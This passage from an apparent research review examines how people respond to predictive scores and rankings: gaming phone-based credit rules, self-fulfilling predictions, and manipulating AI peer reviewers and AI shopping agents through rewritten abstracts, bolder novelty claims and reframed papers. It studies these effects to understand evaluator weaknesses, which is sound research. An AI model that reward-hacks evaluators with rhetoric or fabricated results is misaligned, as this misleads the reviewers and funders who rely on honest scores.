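which is largest when Δ = β/c. A low c therefore means that a small payment produces a large change. The estimated c was about 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. At one cent per unit, the model predicts about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. Receiving calls was harder to manipulate than making them, and patterns such as average call length hardly responded to payment.

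Manipulation was also about twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of ability as for someone at the 10th. In Frankel and Kartik's model, such differences in gaming ability make a score less informative.

The researchers next built two kinds of rule to predict characteristics such as income and intelligence. The standard rule gives each behavior the weight that best predicts the characteristic from ordinary phone use. The robust rule uses the weights that predict it best after people shift their behavior by the expected β/c. For income, the standard rule deducted 0.395 cents per text sent, because higher-income people sent fewer. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents, because texts are easy to manipulate, and kept most of the weight on outgoing calls.

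In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, by using their phones like a high earner or another type of person. Some saw the formula and a calculator that worked out their earnings. Others knew only which characteristic the app was trying to predict, and they were bad at guessing which behavior it rewarded. Those told to look like high earners made about five fewer calls a week and sent about 12 more texts, although the standard rule rewarded more calls and fewer texts. Neither change was statistically significant on its own. But across all the hidden rules, only 39% of the estimated changes were in the rewarded direction, compared with 75% when people could see the formula.

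This makes it more plausible that job applicants also misjudge what an AI rewards, although phone habits are very different from job interviews. It also helps explain why hiding a rule protected its accuracy. The table gives the typical error in the weekly payments across all the characteristics tested. The error is the gap between what a person received and what they should have received given their actual characteristic.

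| Rule | Error when hidden | Error when disclosed | Error the model predicted for disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 | $7.78 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 | $4.02 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule had an error only 9% higher than the hidden standard rule. When both rules were disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% lower (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

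Disclosing the rule therefore reduced accuracy moderately, and designing the rule to anticipate manipulation removed more than half of that loss. The cost model predicted the robust rule's error well but greatly overestimated how much disclosure would increase the standard rule's error. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income to begin with, so the experiment shows little about how much accuracy a strong predictor would lose.

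Björkegren and colleagues studied retraining only in simulations based on the estimated costs. About four rounds of refitting brought the standard rule close to the robust rule, but its performance then worsened. For intelligence, the retrained rule eventually did worse than the original.

The experiment isolates gaming under a known rule, because sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer. It leaves out improvement and the effect of an audience, such as investors, acting on the score. It also gave people little reason to study the rules for months. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report of a fraudster who did so with a real lender, using 30 SIM cards to work out its approval rules before taking $30,000 in a day. A robust rule based on how hard typical users find it to change their behavior might not withstand someone like that. An accelerator that copied the method would also have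 to remeasure how hard each part of an application is to fake whenever new software made one easier.

### Seeing a prediction about yourself

People can also respond to a prediction they have no chance to improve. Bauer and Gill (2023) studied this in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, using a trust game. An investor has 10 units of money and either keeps them or sends them all to a borrower. If the investor sends them, they triple to 30, and the borrower can return any amount, including nothing.

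All 566 participants played the borrower. They first answered a questionnaire, without knowing that a machine-learning model would use their answers to predict whether they would return more than 10 units. Before learning the actual prediction about them, they decided how much to return under each of the two possible predictions. One group knew that the investor had seen the prediction before deciding to send the money, and a second group knew that the investor hadn't. A baseline group received no prediction, and two further groups received predictions from human experts instead of an algorithm.

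| What the borrower knew | Average return after a favorable prediction | Average return after an unfavorable prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The investor had seen the prediction | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| The investor had not seen it | 13.22 | 10.45 |

The baseline group returned 12.15 units on average, so repayments moved toward whichever prediction the borrower considered. When the investor had seen the prediction, the average return was on the predicted side of 10 units for both predictions, so either one would have come true for the average borrower, as either score did in the funding cutoff example.

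Bauer and Gill suggest two reasons for this. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first reference point one is given. An unfavorable prediction that the investor never saw is no evidence of what the investor expects. Even so, borrowers who received one thought the investor expected about 9 units back, compared with nearly 13 in the baseline group. The other is that ambiguity gives people an excuse to be selfish. When the investor had seen an unfavorable prediction and sent the money anyway, borrowers could tell themselves that this investor didn't expect much. They thought the investor expected only about 6 units, and they repaid less. In this situation, the self-fulfilling effect appeared when the prediction came from an algorithm but not when it came from human experts.

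Wrong predictions had the largest effect. Bauer and Gill used a separate survey question to classify borrowers as generally inclined to repay or not. Those inclined to repay returned 13.73 units in the baseline group but only 9.49 after an unfavorable prediction that the investor had seen. Those not inclined to repay returned 9.41 units in the baseline group and 12.46 after a favorable prediction. Correct predictions made no significant difference. Disclosure therefore made some wrong predictions appear correct. The classification is rough, since it correctly identified who would return more than 10 units only 63% of the time in the baseline group.

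The method may also have exaggerated the response. Each borrower considered both predictions, which draws attention to the contrast between them, but a real applicant receives only one. The strongest effect occurs only when an investor ignores an unfavorable prediction, which investors in a pilot study did only 15% of the time.

The game isolates how a disclosed prediction affects the person it describes, since borrowers can't manipulate the prediction and get no reward for changing it. It was played once, for about $3, and the model never retrained on the repayments. Borrowers also kept whatever they didn't return, so an unfavorable prediction gave them an excuse for a choice that already made them money. Founders of a low-scoring startup would gain nothing by doing as badly as predicted, and might work harder to prove the score wrong.

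## Experiments on AI evaluators: how far rewriting moves a score

In the Kenyan phone experiment, participants were bad at guessing what a hidden rule rewarded. An author who expects an AI reviewer has less need to guess, because they can ask a similar model to score their draft. Several experiments have measured how much an author could raise their score this way without changing the research.

### Rewriting only the abstract

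Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, used AI to rephrase the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers. Half were human-written submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and half were AI-generated submissions to Agents4Science, which allows them. The abstract made up about 3.5% of each paper. Two AI reviewers, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, each rated every paper on a ten-point scale, eight times before the change and eight times after.

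With the best of three rephrasing styles, about 38% of papers got a statistically significant increase. The reported gains, 1.31 points from Gemini and 0.88 from GPT, are averages over only those papers. If the other papers' ratings didn't change on average, the gains across all 80 papers would be about 0.5 and 0.3 points. Some of the significant increases may also be due to chance. With three tries per paper at a 5% significance level, up to 15% of papers could show one even if rephrasing had no effect.

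Rephrasing an abstract took about five minutes and cost about $1. It helped most with papers the AI reviewer had clearly rejected. More than half of those papers' scores rose significantly, by an average of at least 1.25 points. Fewer than 30% of borderline papers' scores did, by an average of about 0.75 points. A venue that used AI to discard its lowest-scoring submissions would therefore be relying on the scores that are easiest to raise. Abstracts tuned to one model also raised ratings from other models, though less often, so an author wouldn't need to know which model a venue uses.

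The results were weaker for 20 papers published in *Nature Communications*. Gemini's ratings rose significantly for 20% of them, by an average of 0.66 points. GPT's ratings rose significantly for only one paper, the number expected by chance at the 5% significance level. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the abstract matters less in these papers because the papers are about twice as long.

### Rewriting the whole paper

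In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) had an AI system revise everything except the scientific evidence in more than 500 recent preprints. The system could change the framing, the discussion and the wording of the methods, but not the experiments, figures, equations or numerical results. For up to eight rounds, it revised each paper using the AI reviewer's comments and kept a new version only if it did better than the best one so far.

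Scores rose by an average of 1.47 points with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, 1.24 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 with GPT-5-mini. The average gain overall was 1.21 points out of 10, and three quarters of papers gained at least a full point. Even counting the papers that didn't improve, the effect is much larger than that of rephrasing abstracts. But choosing the best version by noisy scores favors versions that scored high by chance, which exaggerates the gain unless the chosen version is reviewed again.

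Much of the gain came from repeated revision. On a smaller set of papers reviewed by Sonnet 4, a single full rewrite added 0.33 points, repeated revision without instructions to exploit the reviewer added 0.90, and the complete system added 1.53. An author who kept revising in response to AI feedback might therefore get more than half of the gain without trying to game the reviewer.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested single rewrites more broadly, on 60 ICLR submissions with 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model. The reviewers were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rewriting raised scores by 0.45 points on average and cost about $0.25 a paper. Together with Yang and colleagues' results, this suggests that one automatic rewrite raises a score by roughly a quarter to half a point, and a sustained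 search by about one point.

Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, found a smaller effect in a larger sample. Over ten rounds, the open model Qwen3.6-35B reviewed and edited 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for language-technology conferences. The model also scored the unedited papers repeatedly, to measure how much scores vary from run to run.

| What the AI editor could do | Papers whose score rose | Papers whose score fell |
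|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same paper scored again) | 27% | 28% |
| Cosmetic changes only | 36% | 22% |
| Changes under looser instructions | 31% | 25% |
| Anything, including fabricating results | 36% | 28% |

More than a quarter of papers got a higher score when they were rescored without any edits (first row). After cosmetic changes, 36% got a higher score, nine percentage points more than with rescoring alone. The improvement from cosmetic editing was statistically clear but small. The looser instructions closely followed those of Baumann and colleagues but left out the parts that might encourage deeper changes. The effect of these instructions did not reach the researchers' threshold for significance.

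The two studies chose their final versions differently, which probably explains part of the gap between their results. Hatzel and colleagues compared the original paper with the version produced by the tenth round, even if an earlier draft had scored higher. Yang and colleagues discarded failed rewrites, as a determined author would. The larger figure therefore probably better reflects what someone can gain by trying hard, and the smaller one what happens when people accept whatever an AI editor gives them.

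### Which changes matter

Rewriting changes many things at once, so a higher score doesn't show what the reviewer responded to. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the changes. They chose 120 ICLR submissions spread evenly across six bands of human ratings. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each one in opposite directions, for example by making the claims of novelty bolder in one version and more cautious in another. The five reviewers were GPT-5.5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

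| What changed | Average change in rating when increased | Average change in rating when reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the reported evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Boldness of novelty claims | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complexity of the language | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference to the reviewers' scores. The scores depended most on how a paper presented its evidence and claims, and caution about novelty and scope lowered them more than boldness raised them. An author who limits a claim to what the experiments support could lose a third of a point. If authors learn this, they will have a reason to leave out caveats that readers need.

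Yang and colleagues also found that reframing worked better than polishing. Their system accepted 49% of the rounds in which it repositioned a paper relative to earlier work, and 28% of those that included local polishing. This comparison is weaker evidence because the system chose which edits to try on which papers, whereas Li, Wang and colleagues tried every change on every paper.

Reviewers' low original scores also tended to rise after rewriting, and their high scores tended to fall. Chance probably explains much of this. Each combination of manuscript, model and instructions had about one review, so an unusually harsh first score would tend to rise at the next reading whatever the rewrite did. Papers that GPT-5.5 had originally scored between 1 and 3 gained 0.58 points when it rewrote them with bolder novelty claims, and 0.50 when it rewrote them with more cautious ones.

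Applying all six increases together raised ratings by 0.38 points when Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, but only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did. So access to the right model can matter as much as the decision to use one. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, writers with access to different models differ in gaming ability.

Li, Wang and colleagues then gave the rewriting model an AI review to respond to, but this did no better than a second rewrite without one (the average difference was −0.04 points). Yang and colleagues did get large gains from a system built around AI reviews, but much of that gain plausibly came from selection, since their system kept only the versions that scored well.

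### Gaming or improvement?

If an evaluator gives a paper a higher score when only the writing has changed, the evaluator is sensitive to presentation. As Wang and colleagues point out, the higher score alone doesn't show whether the rewrite manipulated the evaluator or made the paper clearer, and reviewers are supposed to judge clarity too. If a better abstract helps a reader understand a sound experiment, the paper deserves some of the increase.

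Clearer writing doesn't explain the pattern of scores very well, though. In the abstract experiment, ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than ratings for presentation. The new abstracts scored no better than the old ones on an automatic measure of fluency, and one style scored slightly worse. Li, Wang and colleagues similarly found that changes in evidence and novelty framing affected ratings of soundness and contribution more than ratings of presentation.

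Some edits were plainly attempts to game the evaluator. One of the three styles in the abstract experiment deliberately exaggerated what the paper had achieved. Baumann and colleagues found that when an automatic rewrite went beyond style, it mostly added interpretations that the results didn't support. Yang and colleagues describe a paper whose score rose from 3 to 6 after a rewrite, although it still tested five methods on two datasets. The first review objected that two datasets were too few. The second softened that objection and praised the datasets as "complementary data regimes", a phrase taken from the rewrite. It also dropped three of the six original criticisms, although the rewrite had fixed none of the problems.

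The cosmetic edits in *Review Arcade* are harder to classify because many clarified a passage or restructured the text, which could help a human reader too. Hatzel and colleagues call for a study in which people review both the original and the edited papers. If human ratings rose as much as the AI's, it would be hard to call the edits gaming.

Substance still affected the AI reviewers' scores. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, papers with real gaps in their experiments could gain, but their scores leveled off at about 5.0 to 5.5 points. In *Review Arcade*, allowing the editing model to fabricate results raised scores no more than cosmetic editing did. This doesn't show that the reviewer caught fabrications, since the model mostly added methodological detail instead of inventing evidence, perhaps because of its safety training.

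### Product descriptions and AI shoppers

Sellers can also write for AI agents that choose between products. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), researchers built a mock online shop with eight items in each product category. The shopping agents were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. After 200 purchases, another AI model, told not to invent features, rewrote the description of one randomly chosen item. The shopping agent then repeated the 200 choices with the items in the same positions.

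The item's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT and 4.8 with Gemini. The standard errors were about 1.3 points, so Claude's increase is barely distinguishable from zero. In three quarters of the combinations of product and shopping agent, the new description made no statistically significant difference. Some of the other gains were large, such as 23.6 points for a phone case with Gemini and 21.8 for a mousepad with GPT. A seller can't count on a rewrite to help, but at this price it may be worth trying on every product.

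The shoppers responded strongly to judgments made by others. In a separate experiment, the researchers assigned badges to products at random. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, the platform's "Overall Pick" badge raised that chance to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT and 43% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" tag lowered it from 10% to between 8% and 9%, while adding 0.1 to the star rating raised it from 10% to between 15% and 20%.

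The "Overall Pick" badge is a public signal, and because the researchers assigned it at random, its effect had nothing to do with quality. If a platform turned an AI evaluator's scores into badges, other AI systems might buy the highest-scoring products in large numbers. Those sales could seem to confirm the scores, as funding did for the startups that investors had found through a ranking. The shop experiment shows only the first step, that the AI shoppers follow the badge.

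### If everyone rewrites

In the shop, only one seller changed a description. The shares of the eight products add up to 100%, so if all eight sellers rewrote theirs, their average gain would be zero. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* leaves open whether simultaneous rewriting would strengthen or weaken the effect on any single product.

The rating gains in the experiments were far from equal, so they could change the order of papers, which equal gains would not. Suppose every author of a clearly rejected paper has the abstract rephrased, and half the papers gain 1.25 points while the rest gain nothing, which roughly matches the results above. If which papers gain is unrelated to merit, two equally good papers will end up 1.25 points apart half the time, and a paper that started one point behind another will overtake it a quarter of the time.

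Scores would also bunch together if weak papers gained more than strong ones. For example, successful rewriting might raise one paper from 3 to 4.25 and another from 5 to 5.75, narrowing the gap from 2 points to 1.5. The randomness of a single AI review is then more likely to put the papers in the wrong order. However, two of the three rephrasing styles also made repeated ratings of the same paper more consistent, which would make such errors less likely.

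Spending more on rewriting might restore some of the original ranking. Li, Zhang and colleagues returned to one paper whose rating had not risen significantly and spent about 17 times as much on it. The larger budget added about one point to an earlier gain of about half a point. If such failures are mostly due to small budgets, the gains could even out if everyone spent heavily on rewriting. But if only some authors can afford to, the ranking will partly depend on how much each one spent.

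These are inferences from experiments that treated each paper separately. The closest direct evidence on universal rewriting comes from Baumann and colleagues, who compared their 60 papers with each other before and after rewriting. The average similarity between papers' abstracts and introductions rose 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529, on a standard measure that gives identical texts a score of 1.

The papers became more alike, but it is unclear whether their scores became less informative. Uniform prose removes a useful clue if careful researchers also tend to write in a recognizable way, but it could help a reviewer see the research if style was only a distraction. Testing this would require rewriting every paper in a pool and checking whether the new scores track an independent measure of quality as well as the old ones did.

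### When the evaluator changes

Most of these experiments keep the AI reviewer or shopper fixed while authors or sellers try to raise their scores, but companies replace their models every few months. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* reports that a model update can drastically change which products an AI agent buys, even when the products stay the same. A description tuned to one version may then lose its advantage.

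Newer models may be harder to game, but the evidence is mixed. Yang and colleagues' system gained less from Sonnet 4.5 than from Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 5 slightly lowered its ratings when GPT-5.5 applied all six rhetorical increases, but raised them by about 0.2 points when Opus 4.8 did. Rewrites also worked across different models, which suggests that evaluators share some weaknesses and that replacing one with another may not prevent gaming.

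Telling evaluators to resist these influences did not work well. Li, Wang and colleagues tried stricter instructions that asked for concrete evidence and told the reviewer not to reward presentation unless the presentation changed the scientific assessment. Ratings fell by an average of 1.36 points, but the effect of rewriting did not consistently shrink. An instruction to ignore position also did little to stop the shopping agents from favoring products near the top of the page. More computation may help more than instructions do. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that position mattered mainly when AI shoppers did little reasoning before answering.

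A developer could go further and use the matched manuscripts from the rhetoric experiment to train a reviewer to give the same score to different versions of the same paper. But authors could then search for whatever the new reviewer still rewards. Wang and colleagues warn that tests against a fixed set of papers can overstate how reliable an evaluator will be once authors adapt to it. Measuring reliability after authors adapt would take an experiment in which the developer updates the reviewer after each round of rewriting.

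## Experiments on rankings: what audiences and competitors do

A higher score does little for an author unless readers, buyers or funders act on it. The best experiments on how audiences respond use two simpler public signals, popularity counts and positions in a list. Researchers have also run contests in which authors edit their texts round after round to climb a ranking. Most of the rewriting experiments lack this repeated competition.

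### The same music market, eight times over

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so they could watch the same market develop eight times.

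People in the group without counts could not follow one another, so the researchers used each song's share of downloads there to measure its quality. They measured inequality by how unevenly downloads were spread across songs, and unpredictability by how much a song's share differed between worlds. If a song had 2% of downloads in one world and 5% in another, for example, the difference was three percentage points.

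Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds with visible counts than in the group without counts. Songs' success was also less predictable, because their shares of downloads differed more between those worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, instead of in a grid in random order. Because the layout and the order changed together, the second experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from position.

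Quality still mattered, in that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Someone who saw only one of the eight worlds would have found a clear set of hits that most people seemed to agree on, and could easily have concluded that those songs were bound to win. Readers of a published AI ranking could make the same mistake, because they also see only one of the possible outcomes.

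*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested a false signal by inverting the popularity of songs in a market with 12,207 participants, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The full inverted ranking did not last, partly because the very best songs eventually recovered. The false counts also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success, and people downloaded fewer songs in total.

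A song can recover from a falsely low ranking as long as some people still try it and like it, whereas Merton's bank could not reopen even after its depositors learned the truth. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes each newcomer as choosing between what is popular and what would appear to be best. A false ranking should therefore be corrected more fully when people can easily judge quality for themselves, as they could in the music market by listening to one song.

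### Position changes what people look at

People may prefer the top of a list because they think the items there are better, or because they get to those items first. A field experiment by the travel site Expedia helps separate these explanations. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analyzed 166,036 hotel searches. The site had listed the hotels in random order in about a third of them.

In the random lists, visitors clicked on hotels in the first five places about six percentage points more often than on hotels below twentieth place, a large difference given that they clicked on only about 4% of the hotels they saw. Hotels near the top sold more only because more people clicked on them. After a click, position made no detectable difference to whether the visitor booked. About 7% of clicks led to a booking, and the estimated gap in that rate between the top five places and those below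 twentieth was almost exactly zero, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points.

Under Expedia's usual ranking, by contrast, hotels near the top also got more bookings per click. Expedia puts the hotels it expects people to want at the top, so an analyst with only these data would have attributed the difference to position when it came from the hotels themselves.

Expedia also reserved a few places in most lists for discount offers on unnamed hotels. When an offer took fifth place, the next hotel moved down to sixth, but its order among the hotels stayed the same. Visitors clicked less on hotels that an offer had pushed down. Ursu concludes that position matters mainly because looking further down the list takes effort, not because visitors infer quality from it. The 2018 published version of *The Power of Rankings* puts the average position effect at $1.92, lower than estimates from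 studies without randomly ordered lists.

The data include only searches with at least one click, so they leave out visitors who saw a random list and left without clicking. People who scroll a long way down may also be more eager to book, which could hide a small advantage in bookings for the top positions after a click.

### How much traffic a search engine can move

In *An Engine Not a Camera*, named after MacKenzie's book, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) recruited 85 volunteers to install a browser extension that sometimes rearranged search results before the page appeared. Over five months, the extension recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

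Google's top result normally received 43% of clicks. Its share fell to 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result, and to about 16% when swapped with the third. When the second and third results were swapped, the second lost about two fifths of its clicks. On Bing, the top result lost 53% of its clicks when it fell from first place, although this estimate rests on only about 500 clicks. On Google pages with shopping boxes, a one-place drop combined with ads and boxes reduced the top result's clicks by 66%.

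These figures give a lower bound on Google's performative power, which is how much it could change people's behavior by changing its ranking rule. If the outcome is whether people click on the usual top result, that power is at least 27 percentage points, the drop in that result's click rate when it moves down two places. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that position effects give such a bound when a small change in scores can swap two neighboring results. An AI ranking of preprints is likely to have many neighbors this close, so even a minor software update could swap papers of nearly equal merit.

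Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt therefore describe all the orders they tried as close to performatively stable. A search engine that sorted results by clicks would tend to keep whichever of these orders it started with, and its click data would seem to support that order.

The clicks still contained information about relevance. Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the usual second or third result did when the extension moved it there. But this difference can be seen only by changing the order and comparing the clicks. An accelerator would need some random variation in its scores for the same reason.

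Position mattered more in searches with many candidate pages. The researchers suspect this is because the top results in those searches are closer in relevance, but they did not test this experimentally. They had contacted the volunteers personally, and the changes were small enough that early testers showed no sign of noticing them. Larger changes are hard to study because users react to the worse results. An earlier experiment on Bing, from the European Commission's case against Google, stopped after a week for this reason.

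### Students competing for first place

When readers favor the top of a list, authors have a reason to compete for it. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, had 52 students compete in 31 contests, each with about five students and a different search query. Students wrote plain texts of up to 150 words, could revise them over eight rounds, and earned better course grades for higher ranks. After each round they saw all the texts in ranked order, but the researchers never told them how the ranking worked. Students could borrow passages, but exact copies went to the bottom.

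The students who lost mostly imitated the winners. Raifer and colleagues followed texts that lost at least four times in a row before winning, and compared them with the winners of those rounds on several measures, such as how many of the query's words they used. Whether a text started above or below the winner on a measure, it tended to move toward the winner's value. Over the rounds, texts generally used more of the query's words and became more repetitive. They also drifted away from the example text everyone started with, but the ranking rule was designed to reward that.

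Imitating the last winner worked well enough to help predict the next one. The researchers trained a program on how each text had changed and how similar it was to the last winner, without information about how the ranking worked. When first place changed hands, the program picked the new winner about 75% of the time, compared with 24% for a random guess. Adding words from the query and dropping very common words such as "the" helped whether or not the last winner had used them. For all other words, adding those the winner had used and dropping those it hadn't helped.

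The contests settled on a kind of text but had not settled on a consistent winner. The winning texts stayed much the same on most measures from round to round, even though different students had often written them. Most students never held first place for more than three rounds in a row, none won more than 11 of a possible 24 times, and only two never won. Raifer and colleagues analyzed wording and rank, so their results don't show whether the texts became more useful to readers.

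Their theory explains why imitation is sensible for somebody who doesn't know the rule. Suppose texts differ along a single line from 0 to 1, and scores fall with distance from one ideal point. Three authors publish at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the one at 0.5 wins. The ideal point must lie between 0.2 and 0.8, because otherwise one of the losers would have won. The author at 0.2 can rule out everything further to the left, so the only useful move is toward the winner.

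Raifer and colleagues assume that rewriting takes a little effort, so losers move to the nearest point that could still be ideal, while the winner stays put. They prove that this behavior is a "minmax regret" equilibrium, in which each author minimizes their largest possible regret, given what the others do. Regret is how much better an author could have done by knowing the rule in advance.

### Language models as competing authors

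Contests between people are slow to run and hard to repeat. *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) replaced the students with small language models, including versions of Llama and Gemma. Four or five copies of one model competed for each query, each with a different persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. The copies saw recent rankings and rewrote their texts for 30 rounds. The researchers repeated the contests with three ranking methods.

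The models' texts lost more of their variety than students' texts did in an earlier contest. The choice of language model also had more effect on how the contests developed than the choice of ranking method. If most applicants write with the same language model, a new scoring rule may therefore do less to make proposals varied than a funder hopes.

The comparison with the students is imperfect, however, because every competitor in a simulated contest used the same underlying model. Some of the extra uniformity may come from that rather than from a stronger tendency of language models to imitate. But the researchers had told the models not to copy and to stay close to their original texts, which should have preserved some variety.

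Models can also learn to compete better. According to *RLRF* (2025), earlier work had found that a language model given a few examples could match human authors in a single round. *RLRF* trains models for contests that last many rounds, using rankings as the reward. The trained models beat those given only examples. An author with such a tool would no longer need to guess what ranks well, as the students did.

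The ranker may itself be a language model. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) cites evidence that such rankers favor text written by language models. This gives human authors a reason to let a model rewrite their work even if the result is no better for readers. Authors who suspect that their reviewers use language models have the same incentive.

*CHASE* (2026) simulates how a body of texts changes when a language model ranks them. For each query, the model ranks the texts five times, with the texts presented in a different order each time, and the simulation averages the results to reduce the effect of presentation order. It then labels the top 10% as winners and compares them with the rest on 25 features, such as length, readability, and number of citations and statistics. The winners' averages on the features that matter become targets for the next stage.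 Because the simulation assumes imitation, it can show where imitation leads but not how much real authors would imitate.

### Why ranking by relevance can make texts alike

Search engines traditionally rank documents by how likely each is to be relevant to the query. This is the best rule for a fixed collection, but Ben Basat and colleagues (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, prove that it can stop being the best once authors respond to it. One reason is that this rule can narrow the range of content.

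Suppose half the people who search for a statistics guide are beginners, at 0 on a scale of difficulty, and half are experts, at 1. A guide's match with a reader is 1 minus the square of the distance between them. A guide pitched at 0.5 matches everybody at 0.75. A guide for beginners matches them perfectly and experts not at all, so its average is 0.5. Ranking by average relevance therefore puts the intermediate guide first, which gives every author a reason to write one. Readers then get a match of 0.75, although they could all have found a perfect match if there were one guide for beginners and one for experts.

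A search engine could try to prevent this by rewarding variety. In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) examine when each of two common methods for doing so leads to a pure equilibrium, in which every author settles on one text and none could gain by changing it while the others keep theirs.

The first method gives a text extra credit for meeting needs that the texts above it left unmet. This changes nothing in the statistics example, because the first middling guide leaves a quarter of each group's need unmet, so the two groups still count equally and another middling guide is still the best addition. Reinman and colleagues prove that whenever readers' needs are spread symmetrically, the middling text is every author's best choice whatever the others write. Authors who respond to each other would therefore settle on identical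 texts after one rewrite each. When the needs are lopsided, for example with three times as many beginners as experts, three authors may have no equilibrium, meaning that at least one of them can always gain by rewriting.

The second method penalizes a text for resembling one ranked above it. Authors then gain nothing by copying, so they publish different texts. A stable outcome always exists with two authors but may not exist with three, even if readers' needs are symmetric.

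| How the search engine rewards variety | Is there always a stable outcome? | Are the texts different in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for unmet needs, symmetric needs | Yes | No |
| Credit for unmet needs, lopsided needs, three or more authors | No | – |
| Penalty for resemblance, two authors | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for resemblance, three or more authors | No | Yes, if one exists |
| Penalty for resemblance, with the rule described below | Yes | Yes |

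Reinman and colleagues' solution is to rank each text by exactly what a reader would gain from it in that place, given the texts above it. One author then has a best text whatever the others do. Given that text, a second author has a best text too, and so on down the list. If each best text is unique, authors who take turns responding to each other will stop changing their texts after at most as many rounds as there are authors. But any author could have written the top text, so the tie-breaking rule decides who gets first place, which in practice might go to the author with the better-known website.

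This solution assumes that authors know the ranking rule and earn exactly what readers gain from their texts. An author who is paid for clicks, or promoted for appearing on a list, has a different incentive, so the guarantee may not hold. In *Search results diversification in competitive search*, Mordo, Reinman and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding variety did reduce imitation among students, who didn't know the ranking rule.

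*Competitive Retrieval* (2024) shows that competing for several queries at once creates another kind of instability. Suppose two authors each divide a text among three topics, and the text that devotes more to a topic ranks first for it. However one author divides the text, the other can win two topics by ignoring one that the first has covered and devoting slightly more than the first to each of the other two. The two authors can't both win two of the three topics, so at least one always has a reason to rewrite.

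*On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (2024) studies whether a search engine can stabilize such contests by adding documents. In the three-topic example, it could add three fixed documents, each with 51% of its attention on a different topic. No author could then win more than one topic, because winning two would take more than 100% of a text's attention. Two authors who specialized in different topics would each win as much as they could, so neither would have a reason to change their text.

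### What carries over to AI quality scores

The effect of position on attention probably carries over best to AI rankings of papers. A scientist facing thousands of new preprints has a harder choice than a traveler looking for a hotel, and a sorted list saves effort even for someone who doubts the evaluator. A score printed on each paper's page saves much less effort, so it would have to work by persuading readers, and the hotel experiment provides little evidence about that.

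A ranking's effect on an audience also depends on how many people use it to find things. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt give the example of a shopping site that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, 70% of them while it is among the top two results. They estimate that Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic with small changes to the results page. If only a tenth of a paper's readers came from an AI ranking, losing half of them would reduce its readership by 5%.

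The finding that position doesn't affect bookings after a click may not apply to AI scores. Expedia's visitors saw hotels in an order, without an AI's verdict on each one. A grant reviewer who sees that an AI gave a proposal 3 out of 10 may read the proposal itself differently. The experiment does suggest that funders could limit the effect of a ranking by reading every proposal before they see the scores.

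False scores may also last longer than false download counts did. A listener can judge a song in minutes, but judging a preprint takes expertise and hours of work, and an investor may wait years to learn whether a startup was any good. In the music market, each download changed the count that the next visitor saw, whereas a fixed AI score doesn't change when readers disagree with it. This keeps the score itself from amplifying a mistake, but it also removes the process that let the best songs recover. If the company later retrains its evaluator on citations or funding, audience reactions will affect the scores again, after a delay.

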